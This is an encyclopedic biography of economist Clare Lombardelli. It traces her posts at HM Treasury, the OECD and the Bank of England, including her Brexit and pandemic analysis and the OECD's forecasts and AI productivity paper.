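# Clare Lombardelli's career at the UK Treasury, the OECD and the Bank of England

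## Education and posts before 2018

Clare Lombardelli is a British economist who has been Deputy Governor for Monetary Policy at the Bank of England since 1 July 2024. Her term runs to 30 June 2029, according to *Clare Lombardelli*, the biography on the Bank's website. She was Chief Economic Adviser to the Treasury from 2018 to 2023, then Chief Economist at the OECD before joining the Bank. Her earlier jobs were less public, and most were in the Treasury or close to it.

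HM Treasury is the UK's finance and economics ministry, headed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer. Its officials prepare the Budget, the government's main yearly statement on tax and spending. The independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the forecasts of the UK economy and public finances behind the Budget.

In May 1997 the government made the Bank of England responsible for setting interest rates, and the Bank must aim for annual consumer price inflation of 2%, as it explained in *Public attitudes to inflation and interest rates* (2007). The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) vote on Bank Rate, which influences the interest rates that commercial banks charge borrowers and pay savers. On 5 November 2026 they voted 8–1 to raise it from 3.75% to 4%, according to EconoTimes' *Lombardelli Says December Bank of England Rate Rise Remains Possible* (2026). The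 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in Paris, gives its member governments economic analysis and advice but has no power to set interest rates.

### Oxford, London and the Bank, 1997–2003

Lombardelli studied Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Magdalen College, Oxford, from 1997 to 2000 and did a master's degree in economics at the London School of Economics (LSE) the following year. These dates come from a CV she wrote while still at the OECD, which the Bank of England published as *Clare Lombardelli*.

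In September 2001 she joined the Bank of England as an economist in monetary assessment and stayed for two years. She analysed exchange rates for the Monetary Policy Committee, which tracks the pound because a weaker pound makes imports more expensive and raises inflation. She also did research, some of it on how committees make decisions.

In *Committees versus individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2002) tested whether committees set interest rates better than individuals do. A large sample of LSE students who knew some economics played a simple game in which they set monetary policy under uncertainty, both alone and in committees of five. The committees did better, partly because a committee can cancel out one member's bad play in a given round. In a version for the Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin*, Lombardelli and her colleagues linked this effect to majority voting. They attributed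 a significant further part of the gain to learning, since members could see which interest rates the others chose. They were surprised that the committees' advantage did not seem to depend on whether members could discuss the decision.

The players were students and the game was a simple imitation of the MPC, so the result applies only loosely to the real committee, but it agreed with an earlier American study by Blinder and Morgan, which used Princeton students. Lombardelli and her colleagues thanked Mervyn King, who became the Bank's Governor in 2003, for motivating the study. More than twenty years later, Lombardelli joined the MPC.

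Her other article from these years, *Public expectations of UK inflation*, written with Saleheen, used a quarterly survey by the polling firm NOP to examine how and why people's expectations of inflation vary with their circumstances. She then stopped publishing research. "As a civil servant I did not publish papers," she wrote in her written evidence to Parliament, *Questionnaire for Clare Lombardelli on her appointment as Deputy Governor* (2024).

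### 2003 or 2005?

Sources give two dates for Lombardelli's move into government, one of which is 2003. Her CV for the Bank of England lists roles at the Treasury, 10 Downing Street (the Prime Minister's office) and the Cabinet Office (which coordinates the work of government) from 2003 to 2018. *Appointment of Clare Lombardelli as Deputy Governor for Monetary Policy* (2024), by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the Bank, gives the same years.

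Clare Lombardelli joined the UK civil service in 2005, according to two government announcements, *Clare Lombardelli appointed as Chief Economic Advisor* (2018) and *Clare Lombardelli appointed as OECD Chief Economist* (2023). The OECD (2023) gave the same year in its own announcement, published on the same day as the second.

Counting the sources on each side does not help much, because the disagreement may well be between her own account and her former employer's. The committee had received her CV, so its report probably follows it. Several press reports give 2005, including one by Markson (2023), *Treasury's top economic adviser to leave for OECD*, which credited her with 18 years in the civil service. But IBTimes UK attributed the date to the ministry in a 2018 profile, and the other reports may well have the same source.

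Two further pieces of evidence do not settle whether she started in 2003 or 2005. The government's 2023 announcement, which gives 2005 as her start date, also quotes James Bowler, then the Treasury's most senior official, on her "almost 20 years in government". His phrase fits 2003 slightly better but is loose enough for either year. *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005), the journal article on the committee experiment, lists all three at the Bank, but the research dated from her time there, so the byline is weak evidence of where she was working in May 2005.

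Lombardelli was in government from 2005 at the latest and, by her own account, from 2003. None of these documents explains the difference. Her CV lists no post between September 2003 and 2007, and none at the Cabinet Office, so neither date can be checked against a job title.

### Labour market policy and the Greek bailout, 2007–2011

The first government post she lists is Deputy Director for Labour Market Policy at the Treasury, which she held from 2007 to 2010, through the global financial crisis and a change of government. Her brief included welfare benefits, and newspapers named her in August 2010 when they covered a dispute over welfare reform. Iain Duncan Smith, the new Work and Pensions Secretary, wanted to reform the benefits system at an up-front cost of £3bn. George Osborne, the Chancellor, balked at the cost and wanted £10bn of cuts elsewhere in Duncan Smith's department to help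 pay for it. City AM's *Minister denies rift between Duncan Smith and Osborne* described Lombardelli as "the Treasury mandarin in charge of welfare reform". Friends of Duncan Smith told the paper that he felt Treasury officials disrespected his staff and that he considered her one of the main culprits. According to IBTimes UK, she had reportedly dismissed his plans as "unaffordable and impractical".

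The complaint about her manner came from unnamed friends of one side in a quarrel over money, and another minister, David Willetts, said he was "not aware" of any acrimony. It is poor evidence about her conduct, though it does help to show that a Treasury official's job includes challenging the cost of other departments' plans.

From November 2010 to July 2011, Lombardelli worked on the Greek debt crisis as a technical adviser for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty and attaches conditions to its loans. Accounts of her role differ. The Fiscal Times and IBTimes UK, in nearly the same words, reported that she was in a team inside the Greek finance ministry that monitored the terms of the bailout. In her CV for the Bank of England, she describes giving the ministry technical advice and support "to develop and deliver the bailout programme".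 An IMF team could both check on the borrower for the lender and help the borrower meet the terms. Her account is more specific than the press reports, and it matches her evidence to Parliament, in which she wrote of "supporting the Greek Authorities".

### Downing Street and the Chancellor's office, 2011–2015

Lombardelli returned to London as Private Secretary for Economic Affairs to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, and held the post until 2012. A private secretary in British government works in a minister's own office and connects the minister with the departments. Stuart Glassborow later held a similar job with the more senior title of Deputy Principal Private Secretary. According to The Strand Group's *Visiting fellows*, he advised the Prime Minister directly on economic and fiscal questions, supported him in meetings with the Chancellor and the Governor of the Bank, and managed relations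 with the Treasury. Lombardelli's duties were probably of the same kind but narrower, given her more junior title.

From 2012 to 2015 she was Principal Private Secretary to Osborne. The Principal Private Secretary runs the Chancellor's private office, decides which papers reach him and when, makes sure the ministry knows what he has decided, and attends his meetings, so few officials see more of him. Conrad Smewing succeeded her. His government profile, *Conrad Smewing*, lists him in the job from 2014, a year before the end date in her CV. The overlap may only reflect how each of them rounded the dates.

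### Director of Strategy, Planning and Budget, 2015–2018

Lombardelli's last post before her 2018 promotion was Director of Strategy, Planning and Budget, which some biographies shorten to "Budget Director". She led the teams that advised on the Budget's overall design, content and delivery, and on the Finance Bill, which turns its tax measures into law. The government's 2018 announcement described her as the "lead advisor to the Chancellor on fiscal events", meaning Budgets and similar statements. The Chancellor was Osborne at first and, from July 2016, Philip Hammond.

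The job also put her on the Treasury's executive board, where she served from 2015 until she left for the OECD in 2023.

### Official or political adviser?

The 2018 press profiles described her as a former "economic advisor" to Cameron, and less precise accounts also use "advisor" for her work for Osborne. The term is ambiguous in British government because ministers take advice from both career officials and political appointees whose formal title is "special adviser".

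Career officials are appointed on merit and stay in their jobs when ministers change. The Institute for Government, a think tank, traces this principle to the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, which proposed replacing patronage with entry by examination. Parliament put it into law in the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, under which the civil service code must require officials to serve the government of the day objectively and impartially, "whatever its political complexion".

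A special adviser is a temporary civil servant whom a minister chooses, with the Prime Minister's written approval. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) exempts them from the rules on merit and impartiality. They may add party political content to speeches, brief the minister's party and, with the minister's authority, put a party view to the media. They may not authorise public spending or suppress officials' advice to ministers, though they may comment on that advice. The appointment ends when the minister leaves the government or moves to another post.

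Lombardelli's career fits that of a permanent civil servant. She worked at the Treasury under a Labour government, stayed when the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took over in 2010, and kept the Budget post when Hammond replaced Osborne. A special adviser would have had to leave or obtain a new appointment each time. A Principal Private Secretary can also stay when the minister changes, and Smewing served both Osborne and Hammond in that job.

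Government lists of special advisers also suggest that Lombardelli was a civil servant rather than a political appointee. *Special Advisers in Post 19 October*, from 2012, lists Rupert Harrison and Eleanor Shawcross as Osborne's appointees to his Council of Economic Advisers. HM Treasury's *Special Advisers' Quarterly Information* for the last three months of that year includes both of them and four others, but not Lombardelli. The government's *SpAd list as at 30 november 2014* gives his appointees to the council as Harrison, Jennifer Donnellan, Eleanor Wolfson and Neil O'Brien. Jeremy Hunt, who was Chancellor when Lombardelli left for the OECD, called her "an exceptional civil servant".

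Lombardelli advised Cameron and Osborne, so the press wording fairly describes her daily work, but neither man had picked her as a political ally.

### King's College London and Nuffield College

Lombardelli kept links with two universities while working in government. At King's College London she taught post-war UK economic history and economic policy making from 2017 to 2022. She began as a visiting research fellow and became a visiting professor in 2018, at the same time as Simon Case, later the head of the civil service. The Strand Group announced in *Simon Case and Clare Lombardelli appointed as Visiting Professors at King's* that both would continue to help with its teaching, events and research.

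She probably taught on "The Treasury and Economic History since 1945", a postgraduate course that King's runs with the Treasury, because its subject matches hers. The course grew out of a worry about institutional memory. According to History & Policy, Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official until 2016, had noticed that hardly anyone else in the ministry had been in post during the recession of the early 1990s. He supported historical seminars for staff and then helped set up the partnership with King's, in which serving Treasury officials teach alongside former ministers. Lombardelli told Parliament that the teaching had given her "an understanding of the lessons from history".

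She is a visiting fellow at Nuffield College, Oxford. She told the Treasury Committee in March 2024 that she would keep both academic roles while Deputy Governor, and her Bank of England biography still listed both in February 2025.

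## Chief Economic Adviser to the Treasury, 2018–2023

On 31 January 2018 the government announced that Lombardelli would become Director General, Economics and Chief Economic Adviser to the Treasury on 3 April. A director general ranks below a permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs a ministry. According to *Clare Lombardelli appointed as Chief Economic Advisor*, she replaced Sir David Ramsden, who had joined the Bank of England in September 2017.

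IBTimes UK reported that she was the first woman in the post. This is plausible, but no official source supports it, including the official announcement. Johnstone (2018), in *Clare Lombardelli appointed as Treasury's chief economic advisor*, reported that the Government Economic Service, the professional body of economists in government, would have two female heads for the first time. That is a separate office, so Johnstone's report does not confirm the IBTimes UK claim.

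### Duties of the office

Lombardelli ran two groups of officials, as she described in her evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 9, Individual Witness Statement of Clare Lombardelli* (2026). The Economics Group models and analyses the economy, and the Fiscal Group studies whether the public finances are sustainable and how much the government needs to borrow. Through them she advised the Chancellor and the Prime Minister on the economy as a whole and on the overall balance of tax, spending and borrowing. In a statement to the same inquiry (2026), the Treasury's economics director, who reported to the Chief Economic Adviser, called the holder of that post the Chancellor's "primary adviser" on these subjects.

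She led the Government Economic Service jointly with Sam Beckett, who worked first at the business department and later at the Office for National Statistics (ONS). They chaired the board that oversees the service's recruitment and training, and spoke for the profession inside and outside government.

She was also accounting officer for the Exchange Equalisation Account, which holds the UK's currency reserves. An accounting officer answers personally to Parliament for the public money in their charge. In her evidence to Parliament, Lombardelli said she set the strategy for the reserves and monitored how it was carried out. According to her CV, she also managed the Treasury's relations with the OBR, the Royal Mint and the Debt Management Office, which borrows for the government by selling bonds known as gilts.

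The permanent secretary, not the Chief Economic Adviser, manages the Treasury and chairs its executive board. Sir Tom Scholar held that post for most of Lombardelli's term. The OBR has produced the official economic forecast since 2010, and Lombardelli told MPs in December 2018 that the Treasury and the rest of Whitehall no longer had any capability for short-term macroeconomic forecasting. Other directors general were responsible for designing particular tax, welfare and business schemes.

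### The Treasury's seat at the MPC

The Treasury sets the MPC's remit, including the inflation target, and the committee alone decides how to meet it. Lombardelli attended its meetings as the Treasury's representative, not as a member, and had no vote. According to her witness statement, she told the committee about the government's economic and fiscal policy, including measures that ministers had decided on but not yet announced. She took no part in its deliberations on monetary policy, and afterwards told the Chancellor what it had decided.

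During the pandemic she also put the Bank in touch with government experts it had not dealt with before, such as the Chief Medical Officer.

In April 2024, Keir Mather, a member of the Treasury Committee, asked Lombardelli about quantitative easing, in which the Bank creates money to buy bonds. He wanted to know whether she had taken a view on its effectiveness when the Bank carried out £450bn of it during the pandemic. She replied that she had not, because the decision belonged to the MPC. The Treasury's role was to indemnify the Bank against losses. The MPC did make the decision, although the indemnity gave the Treasury a large financial interest in the result.

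### The 2018 analysis of leaving the EU

Brexit brought the first big public test of her term. The UK had voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, and by November 2018 the government had negotiated a withdrawal agreement and a political declaration on future relations. On 28 November, ahead of the vote on the deal, ministers laid a long-term economic analysis before Parliament, according to Hansard's *Exiting the European Union* (2018). Several departments had produced it jointly. Lombardelli answered MPs' questions about it on 4 December, and again the next day with the Chancellor, Philip Hammond.

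HM Government's *EU Exit* (2018) compared four possible trading relationships with the existing one. It estimated how much each would add to the cost of trade in each sector through tariffs and "non-tariff barriers" such as customs checks and differing regulations. These costs were put into a computable general equilibrium model, which calculates how businesses and households adjust to new prices until the economy settles, in this case after about 15 years.

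The table gives their central estimates of the percentage difference from the 2018 arrangements. EEA stands for the European Economic Area, whose members belong to the EU's single market.

| Scenario | GDP, migration rules unchanged | GDP, no net inflow of EEA workers | GDP per person, no net inflow of EEA workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's July 2018 White Paper: near-frictionless trade in goods | −0.6 | −2.5 | −1.2 |
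| White Paper with higher non-tariff barriers | −2.1 | −3.9 | −2.7 |
| EEA-type: in the single market, outside the customs union | −1.4 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Average free trade agreement: no tariffs, typical other barriers | −4.9 | −6.7 | −5.4 |
| No deal: World Trade Organization terms | −7.7 | −9.3 | −8.1 |

The ranges around these figures were wide. With migration rules unchanged, the estimate for no deal ran from 6.3% to 9.0% below the baseline. Officials expected the economy to grow in every scenario, so −4.9 means an economy 4.9% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

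Officials had assumed ambitious new trade deals with countries outside the EU, but these made up for little of the loss. Lombardelli explained to MPs that trade depends on the other economy's size and distance, and that 49% of UK trade was already with the EU.

MPs complained that officials had not modelled the deal they were about to vote on. Scholar answered that the political declaration allowed for a range of outcomes between the White Paper and a standard free trade agreement. Officials had also not modelled the "backstop", the fallback arrangement for the Irish border. Lombardelli said that the model needed more detail on tariffs and other barriers than the backstop provided.

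More fundamentally, the model assumed full employment by the end of the 15 years, so it could not show who might lose work before then. Alison McGovern asked whether it therefore missed the lasting damage to a place whose main industry had collapsed, and Lombardelli agreed that it did. The Bank of England had published short-term scenarios, but the committee continued to criticise the government for giving no short-term analysis by sector and region, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury told to update Brexit economic analysis*.

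The results also depended on the assumptions used. Lombardelli told MPs that ministers had set these and the Cabinet had signed them off. In the second hearing, *The UK's economic relationship with the European Union* (2018), Steve Baker quoted an estimate by the think tank Open Europe that leaving without a deal would cost only 2.2% by 2030. Lombardelli attributed most of the gap between this and the government's estimate to two differences. Open Europe had assumed more deregulation, in areas where the government had promised not to cut standards, and had made different assumptions about tariff cuts and whether the EU would check British goods.

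In April 2024 Mather asked her whether she still stood by the estimate that a free trade agreement would reduce GDP per person by about 5%. She called the work "sound and rigorous" and said the estimate was plausible if its assumptions held. She added that the relationship the UK agreed with the EU matched none of the scenarios, and that nobody could now separate the effects of Brexit from those of later shocks. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means that GDP since 2018 cannot confirm or refute the estimate. The estimate can only be tested against other studies, and she said many had reached similar results.

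### The pandemic

Lombardelli pointed Parliament to one speech from her years at the Treasury, on Covid, in place of published papers. The speech was her inaugural lecture as a visiting professor, which she gave at King's College London on 29 June 2022, according to The Strand Group's *Clare Lombardelli 'COVID & the UK Economy'* (2022).

UK GDP fell by 9.3% in 2020, and over two financial years the government borrowed £330bn more than the OBR had forecast before the pandemic. Lombardelli, in *Covid and the UK Economy*, explained why officials had found it so hard to follow events. The first official estimate of monthly GDP comes 45 days after the month ends, which was far too late when conditions changed daily. The Treasury found quicker information in four places:

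- The ONS set up new surveys of businesses, some of them within ten days of the first lockdown.
- Private companies supplied data, including restaurant bookings from OpenTable, movements from Google and information from the financial firm Revolut.
- Other countries had met the virus earlier or had chosen different restrictions. Officials compared Sweden with Norway, for example.
- Academic economists answered specific questions through a matching service that the Treasury set up with the Royal Economic Society.

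Lombardelli said models were less useful, and that officials could have built them "all day long, and they would have been wrong". She gave two reasons. First, to estimate what a lockdown costs, an economist must know what would have happened without one, and nobody knew how the virus or the public would have behaved. Second, people adapted. In the first lockdown 24% of firms paused trading, but only 11% did in the second, in November 2020. An estimate based on the first would have greatly exaggerated the cost of the second.

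One comparison in the speech's notes supports her. In March 2020 the OBR gave the Treasury a scenario in which GDP fell by 35% in the second quarter. Once Treasury officials had some early data, they estimated the fall industry by industry and arrived at 20–25%. GDP fell by a little over 20% across the first two quarters. The officials' advantage in estimating later was that they had this data.

Officials built "epi-macro" models, which combine the spread of a disease with economic activity. Lombardelli found them helpful for comparing measures such as masks and testing, but small changes in their assumptions produced large changes in the results. She told the inquiry in November 2023 that the Treasury had "no estimated cost of a lockdown" (*Treasury had no estimated cost of lockdown, says former chief economic adviser*, The Independent) and denied that it had shared its analysis selectively.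 She later argued in a witness statement that more epi-macro modelling would probably not have improved decisions much. She was judging her own teams' work, so the inquiry has reason to weigh that opinion against others.

Borrowing was closer to her direct responsibilities. Before the pandemic the Treasury had asked the Debt Management Office to raise £156bn in 2020–21. As tax receipts fell and costs rose, officials could not wait for an OBR forecast, so they estimated the government's cash needs themselves and asked the office to raise £45bn in April alone. It raised £58bn that month and almost £500bn over the year, more than double the previous record, set during the financial crisis.

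### The furlough scheme

The largest measure in her speech was the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, or furlough, which paid much of the wages of employees whose work had stopped. It cost £70bn and supported nearly 12 million jobs, almost 9 million of them at its peak in May 2020. Lombardelli argued that the shock was temporary and did not come from a need to restructure the economy. Most of the jobs would be viable again once restrictions ended, so it made sense to keep people attached to them.

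Unemployment peaked at 5.2%. Treasury officials calculated that it could have reached 9–12%, using Okun's law, a rule of thumb that unemployment rises by about half a percentage point for every point GDP falls. Lombardelli concluded that furlough "did prevent mass unemployment".

The scheme very probably kept unemployment down, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Okun's law is based on earlier downturns, and she argued that the usual economic relationships had broken down in this one. She acknowledged in the same speech that nobody knows what unemployment would have been without the scheme. Shortly before the scheme closed in September 2021, 1.2 million people were still on it, but unemployment did not rise after the closure, which fits her view that most of the jobs were worth preserving.

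Critics thought that furlough, by freezing people in their old jobs, might have worsened the shortages that followed the pandemic. Lombardelli called this too simple, because the United States took a very different approach and had shortages too. But she did not recommend furlough as a standard remedy, because in most recessions some workers need to move to new jobs and it can hold them back.

Lombardelli's teams contributed to furlough by supplying analysis of the wider economy, which showed, for example, that employment would need support in every sector. In her witness statement, she said that she "was not responsible for microeconomic policy" and that other directors general oversaw the design of individual schemes. The speech, in which she often said "we", and Davies's 2021 interview with her in *Frontline stories*, subtitled "designing furlough at HM Treasury", are less exact and could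 suggest a larger role.

### The mini-budget of September 2022

In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced the mini-budget, a large package of tax cuts, without an OBR forecast. Financial markets reacted badly, and the Bank had to deal with trouble in liability-driven investment, a pension fund strategy. Angela Eagle, another member of the Treasury Committee, questioned Lombardelli about these events in April 2024.

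Lombardelli said it was unusual for the government to put together such a large package so quickly and to announce it without a forecast. Ministers normally settle Budget measures well before the announcement so that the OBR has time to calculate their effects. Hammond had told the committee in 2018 that the Treasury must give the OBR at least ten weeks' notice. The OBR's forecast then shows how the measures will affect the public finances. That information was missing in September 2022, and Lombardelli said markets seemed surprised by the package's content and "perhaps the approach".

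Eagle said that the measures had taken the Bank by surprise. Lombardelli, who was supposed to tell the MPC about decisions before ministers announced them, replied that the MPC's processes had worked as usual and that she had "shared the information that was available". Her reply suggests that she may have had little to share, since a Treasury representative can pass on only what ministers have decided and officials know, and a rushed package leaves little time for ministers to decide or officials to find out. She did not say how much she had known, or when.

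She saw no need for new channels between the Treasury and the Bank, because the normal process with the OBR "doesn't raise these problems". She also declined to criticise Truss. When Eagle asked what signal the dismissal of the Treasury's permanent secretary had sent to markets, she said others had already addressed that.

### Private advice

Lombardelli's public evidence does not show what she advised ministers to do in any of these three cases. It does not establish whether she warned against publishing the mini-budget without a forecast, whether she favoured a particular form of Brexit, or how she thought ministers should weigh the economic costs of a lockdown. She told the inquiry that during the pandemic she saw no barriers to giving the Chancellor frank advice, but that describes the working atmosphere, not her advice. The Chancellor's private office kept records of advice and meetings.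 Civil servants defend the government's published analysis in public and keep their disagreements private, so her silence is not evidence that she agreed.

### Honours and successor

The Academy of Social Sciences elected Lombardelli a Fellow in 2021. She became a Companion of the Order of the Bath, an honour that often goes to senior civil servants, in the 2022 Birthday Honours.

After Lombardelli moved to the OECD, the government named Beckett as her successor on 10 May 2023. According to HM Treasury's *New Chief Economic Adviser to the Treasury appointed*, Beckett became sole head of the Government Economic Service and took the title of Second Permanent Secretary, a higher rank than Lombardelli had held in the job.

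## Chief Economist of the OECD, 2023–2024

On 13 January 2023 the OECD and the UK government announced that Lombardelli would be the OECD's next Chief Economist. The OECD said it had chosen her through a "highly competitive merit-based selection process" and that she would start on 2 May. In its announcement, *Clare Lombardelli appointed as OECD Chief Economist*, the government added that no British person had held the post for thirty years. Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor, said it was "great to have a Brit in the role", although the Chief Economist advises all the OECD's members and does not represent any one country.

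The government said she would replace Laurence Boone, a French economist who had held the post since 2018. By then Álvaro Santos Pereira, a director in the OECD's Economics Department, had been doing the job for six months. He was acting Chief Economist from July 2022 to May 2023, according to the OECD (2024).

She probably started in May 2023, because the OECD named an exact day in advance and Pereira's acting term ended that month. Her CV for the Bank of England and the Treasury Committee's report on her later appointment to the Bank both give April. A profile on the OECD website gives May, but it wrongly lists her as the Treasury's Chief Economic Adviser "since 2005". The error probably comes from confusing her 2018 promotion with her entry into the civil service, which the OECD dates to 2005.

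### Duties of the office

The Chief Economist heads the Economics Department, which had about 200 staff in Lombardelli's time. Its best-known product is a quarterly forecast of the world economy for about the next two years. During her tenure, the department also studied more than 50 individual economies, some outside the OECD, and advised their governments. A separate research programme covers longer-term subjects such as productivity, ageing populations, climate change and economic security.

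Lombardelli was also the OECD's finance deputy at the G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies. Finance deputies are the senior officials who prepare the meetings of finance ministers and central bank governors.

The post gave Lombardelli no power over policy. She advised dozens of governments, largely in public, and they could ignore her, whereas at the Treasury she had advised one government, largely in private, about decisions its ministers were about to take. Much of the OECD's advice was general. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Thérèse Coffey, a Conservative MP, quoted the OECD's view on interest rates and asked when the UK would cut them. Lombardelli replied that the OECD gave that advice "to all countries".

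Lombardelli contributed ideas and comments to the department's research, but she wrote to the committee in March 2024, "I am not the author of these papers." She did co-author a chapter on high inflation and labour markets for a book from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. She told MPs that specialist teams built the forecasting models and that her part was to question and test their work.

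### Forecasts from June 2023 to May 2024

The OECD publishes a full *Economic Outlook* twice a year and a shorter interim forecast in between. It published five forecasts during Lombardelli's term. Central banks had raised interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and it was unclear how much this would damage the economy.

Lombardelli published her first editorial, *A Long Unwinding Road*, on 7 June 2023, five weeks after she started. Lombardelli (2023) expected a recovery that would be weak by past standards. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, was falling too slowly, and she thought some central banks might have to raise rates again. She said governments should withdraw energy subsidies as prices fell but keep support for the households that needed it most. She argued that this would also help central banks by reducing the demand that was pushing up prices. The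 OECD (2023) press release attributed part of the persistent core inflation to higher profits in some sectors. Lombardelli later told MPs that OECD analysis from about this time had found that in most economies profit margins rose first and wages caught up later.

In September the OECD (2023) expected interest rates in many countries to stay at or near their current levels into 2024. Lombardelli told the press conference that tighter monetary policy was "necessary to reduce inflation, but it is painful" (eNCA, *OECD sees 'sub-par' global growth as high rates bite*).

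By 29 November the central forecast was for a "soft landing", in which inflation falls without a recession. Lombardelli (2023) warned in *Restoring growth* that this was "far from guaranteed", because the usual relationship between inflation, output and jobs had changed and the effect of higher rates was hard to judge. She thought inflation might persist in the United States, where the economy was stronger than expected, while the euro area had yet to feel the full effect of higher rates and might suffer more than the forecast allowed for. In the accompanying press release from the OECD (2023), she told governments to start dealing with the costs of ageing populations and climate change.

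The OECD (2024) softened its advice on interest rates in February 2024. It now saw some room for cuts as inflation fell, provided that policy stayed tight enough to finish bringing inflation down. Attacks on ships in the Red Sea were a new threat to prices, as they had forced many ships to go round Africa. Shipping costs had doubled, and the OECD estimated that if they stayed at that level, consumer price inflation in its member countries would be 0.4 percentage points higher after about a year.

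In her last editorial, *An unfolding recovery*, published on 2 May, Lombardelli (2024) wrote of "cautious optimism". Inflation was falling faster than expected and unemployment was at or near record lows. But she called the longer-term state of public finances "worrying" and urged governments to begin repairing them, although there was "never an attractive time to do this".

The table gives the OECD's figures for annual GDP growth, in per cent, in each of the five forecasts.

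| Forecast | World, 2023 | World, 2024 | World, 2025 | United States, 2024 | Euro area, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 2.7 | 2.9 | – | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| September 2023 | 3.0 | 2.7 | – | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| November 2023 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| February 2024 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| May 2024 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

The OECD's forecast for world growth in 2024 moved by no more than 0.4 points in eleven months, but two large revisions within it partly offset each other. The OECD raised its forecast for American growth with each update, by 1.6 points in all, and roughly halved its forecast for the euro area. In June 2023 it had expected the euro area to grow faster than the United States in 2024. The revisions went in the directions Lombardelli had flagged as risks in November, though much of the change had already happened by then.

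In June 2023 the OECD expected inflation in its member countries to average 4.3% in 2024. It raised this forecast to 5.2% in November and lowered it to 5.0% in May 2024 (OECD, 2024).

In April 2024 Lombardelli played down a forecast that the OECD had made in February. Stephen Hammond, another Conservative MP, reminded her that the OECD had expected the United States and the euro area to cut interest rates before the UK. She told him not to "overweight" that judgement. American growth and inflation had since turned out higher, and investors now thought that European central banks might cut before the Federal Reserve.

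### The OECD and the Bank of England on UK growth

In February 2024 the Bank of England and the OECD published forecasts for the UK within four days of each other, and the OECD predicted noticeably higher growth. The Treasury Committee asked Lombardelli to explain the difference, since she was responsible for the OECD's forecast and would soon help produce the Bank's. She set out the figures in her written answers.

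| | OECD, 5 February | Bank of England, 1 February |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2024 | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| GDP growth, 2025 | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| Inflation, 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Inflation, 2025 | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Different methods could explain some of the gap. OECD economists forecast each country, combine the results into a world forecast and then adjust the country forecasts until they are all consistent. This suits an organisation whose members want to know about the world economy, but it leaves less room for detail on any one country. The Bank uses far more information about the UK, and the MPC adds its own judgement.

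The Bank and the OECD also base their forecasts on different assumptions about interest rates and exchange rates. The Bank uses the path of interest rates that financial markets expect, whereas the OECD, in its twice-yearly forecasts, forms its own view of what central banks will do.

Lombardelli thought the largest difference was probably about supply, meaning how much the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. The OECD expected supply to grow faster. She suspected that high migration was one reason, since more workers can produce more, and thought OECD staff had probably also given weight to recent government reforms. The OECD's growth forecast was closer to the OBR's than to the Bank's.

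The forecasts for 2025 fit her explanation. An economy with more capacity can grow faster with less inflation, and the OECD forecast higher growth and lower inflation than the Bank for that year. For 2024 it forecast higher growth but slightly higher inflation, so something else must also have contributed to the difference. She told MPs that she did not know "the precise detail" of why the Bank's growth forecast was lower, so her explanation is best read as an informed guess.

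The OECD's next full forecast was due on 2 May, two months before Lombardelli joined the Bank. To avoid a conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, she took no part in its judgements about the UK. Her successor and the department's other leaders made them. She would soon be voting on UK interest rates, and an OECD forecast in her name could have looked like a hint about her vote or an attempt to agree with her future colleagues.

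In May, the OECD cut its UK growth forecasts to 0.4% for 2024 and 1.0% for 2025, according to Sharecast's *UK economic growth to remain 'sluggish'*. The new forecasts were closer to the Bank's February figures, but Lombardelli had stood aside, so they don't show whether she had changed her mind.

### The OECD's paper on artificial intelligence

On 16 April 2024, the day Lombardelli gave evidence to the Treasury Committee, the OECD published *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a long paper reviewing existing research on the economics of AI. Three economists from her department and two from LUISS, a university in Rome, wrote it. They treated AI as a production technology that combines software, skills, data and computing power to produce predictions, text, computer code and other outputs. They thanked Lombardelli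 for guidance, but the views are theirs and not the OECD's official position.

Filippucci and colleagues' main finding was that AI clearly helped some firms and workers, but that nobody could yet tell how much it would raise productivity across whole economies. In studies of older kinds of AI, firms using it were 0 to 11% more productive. In experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, workers did particular tasks 10 to 56% better. The researchers warned against reading the second range as a forecast for firms, because it came from single tasks and often from companies that were unusually keen to try the technology.

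Estimates for the whole economy were much further apart. The investment bank Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for about a decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected a total gain of less than 1% over ten years.

Part of the uncertainty concerns where people will work. In an example from Filippucci and colleagues, half of all workers are in IT, where productivity grows by 3% a year, and half are in personal services, where it grows by 1%, so average growth is 2%. If AI replaces enough IT workers to cut their share of the workforce to a fifth, average growth falls to 1.4%, even though productivity growth has not slowed in either industry. The economy would still be more productive than before AI, but its productivity would grow more slowly from then on.

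Much also depended on how many firms would use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the OECD's blog, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2024) reported that fewer than 5% of American firms were using it in early 2024. They wanted governments first to protect competition and widen access to AI, and to prepare training and redistribution for people who might lose their jobs.

### Her own views on AI in 2024

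Lombardelli mentioned the paper to MPs that morning as "a quick plug" when Harriett Baldwin, the committee's chair, asked how the Bank might use AI. Lombardelli called AI a "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for an invention, such as electricity or the computer, that changes many industries at once.

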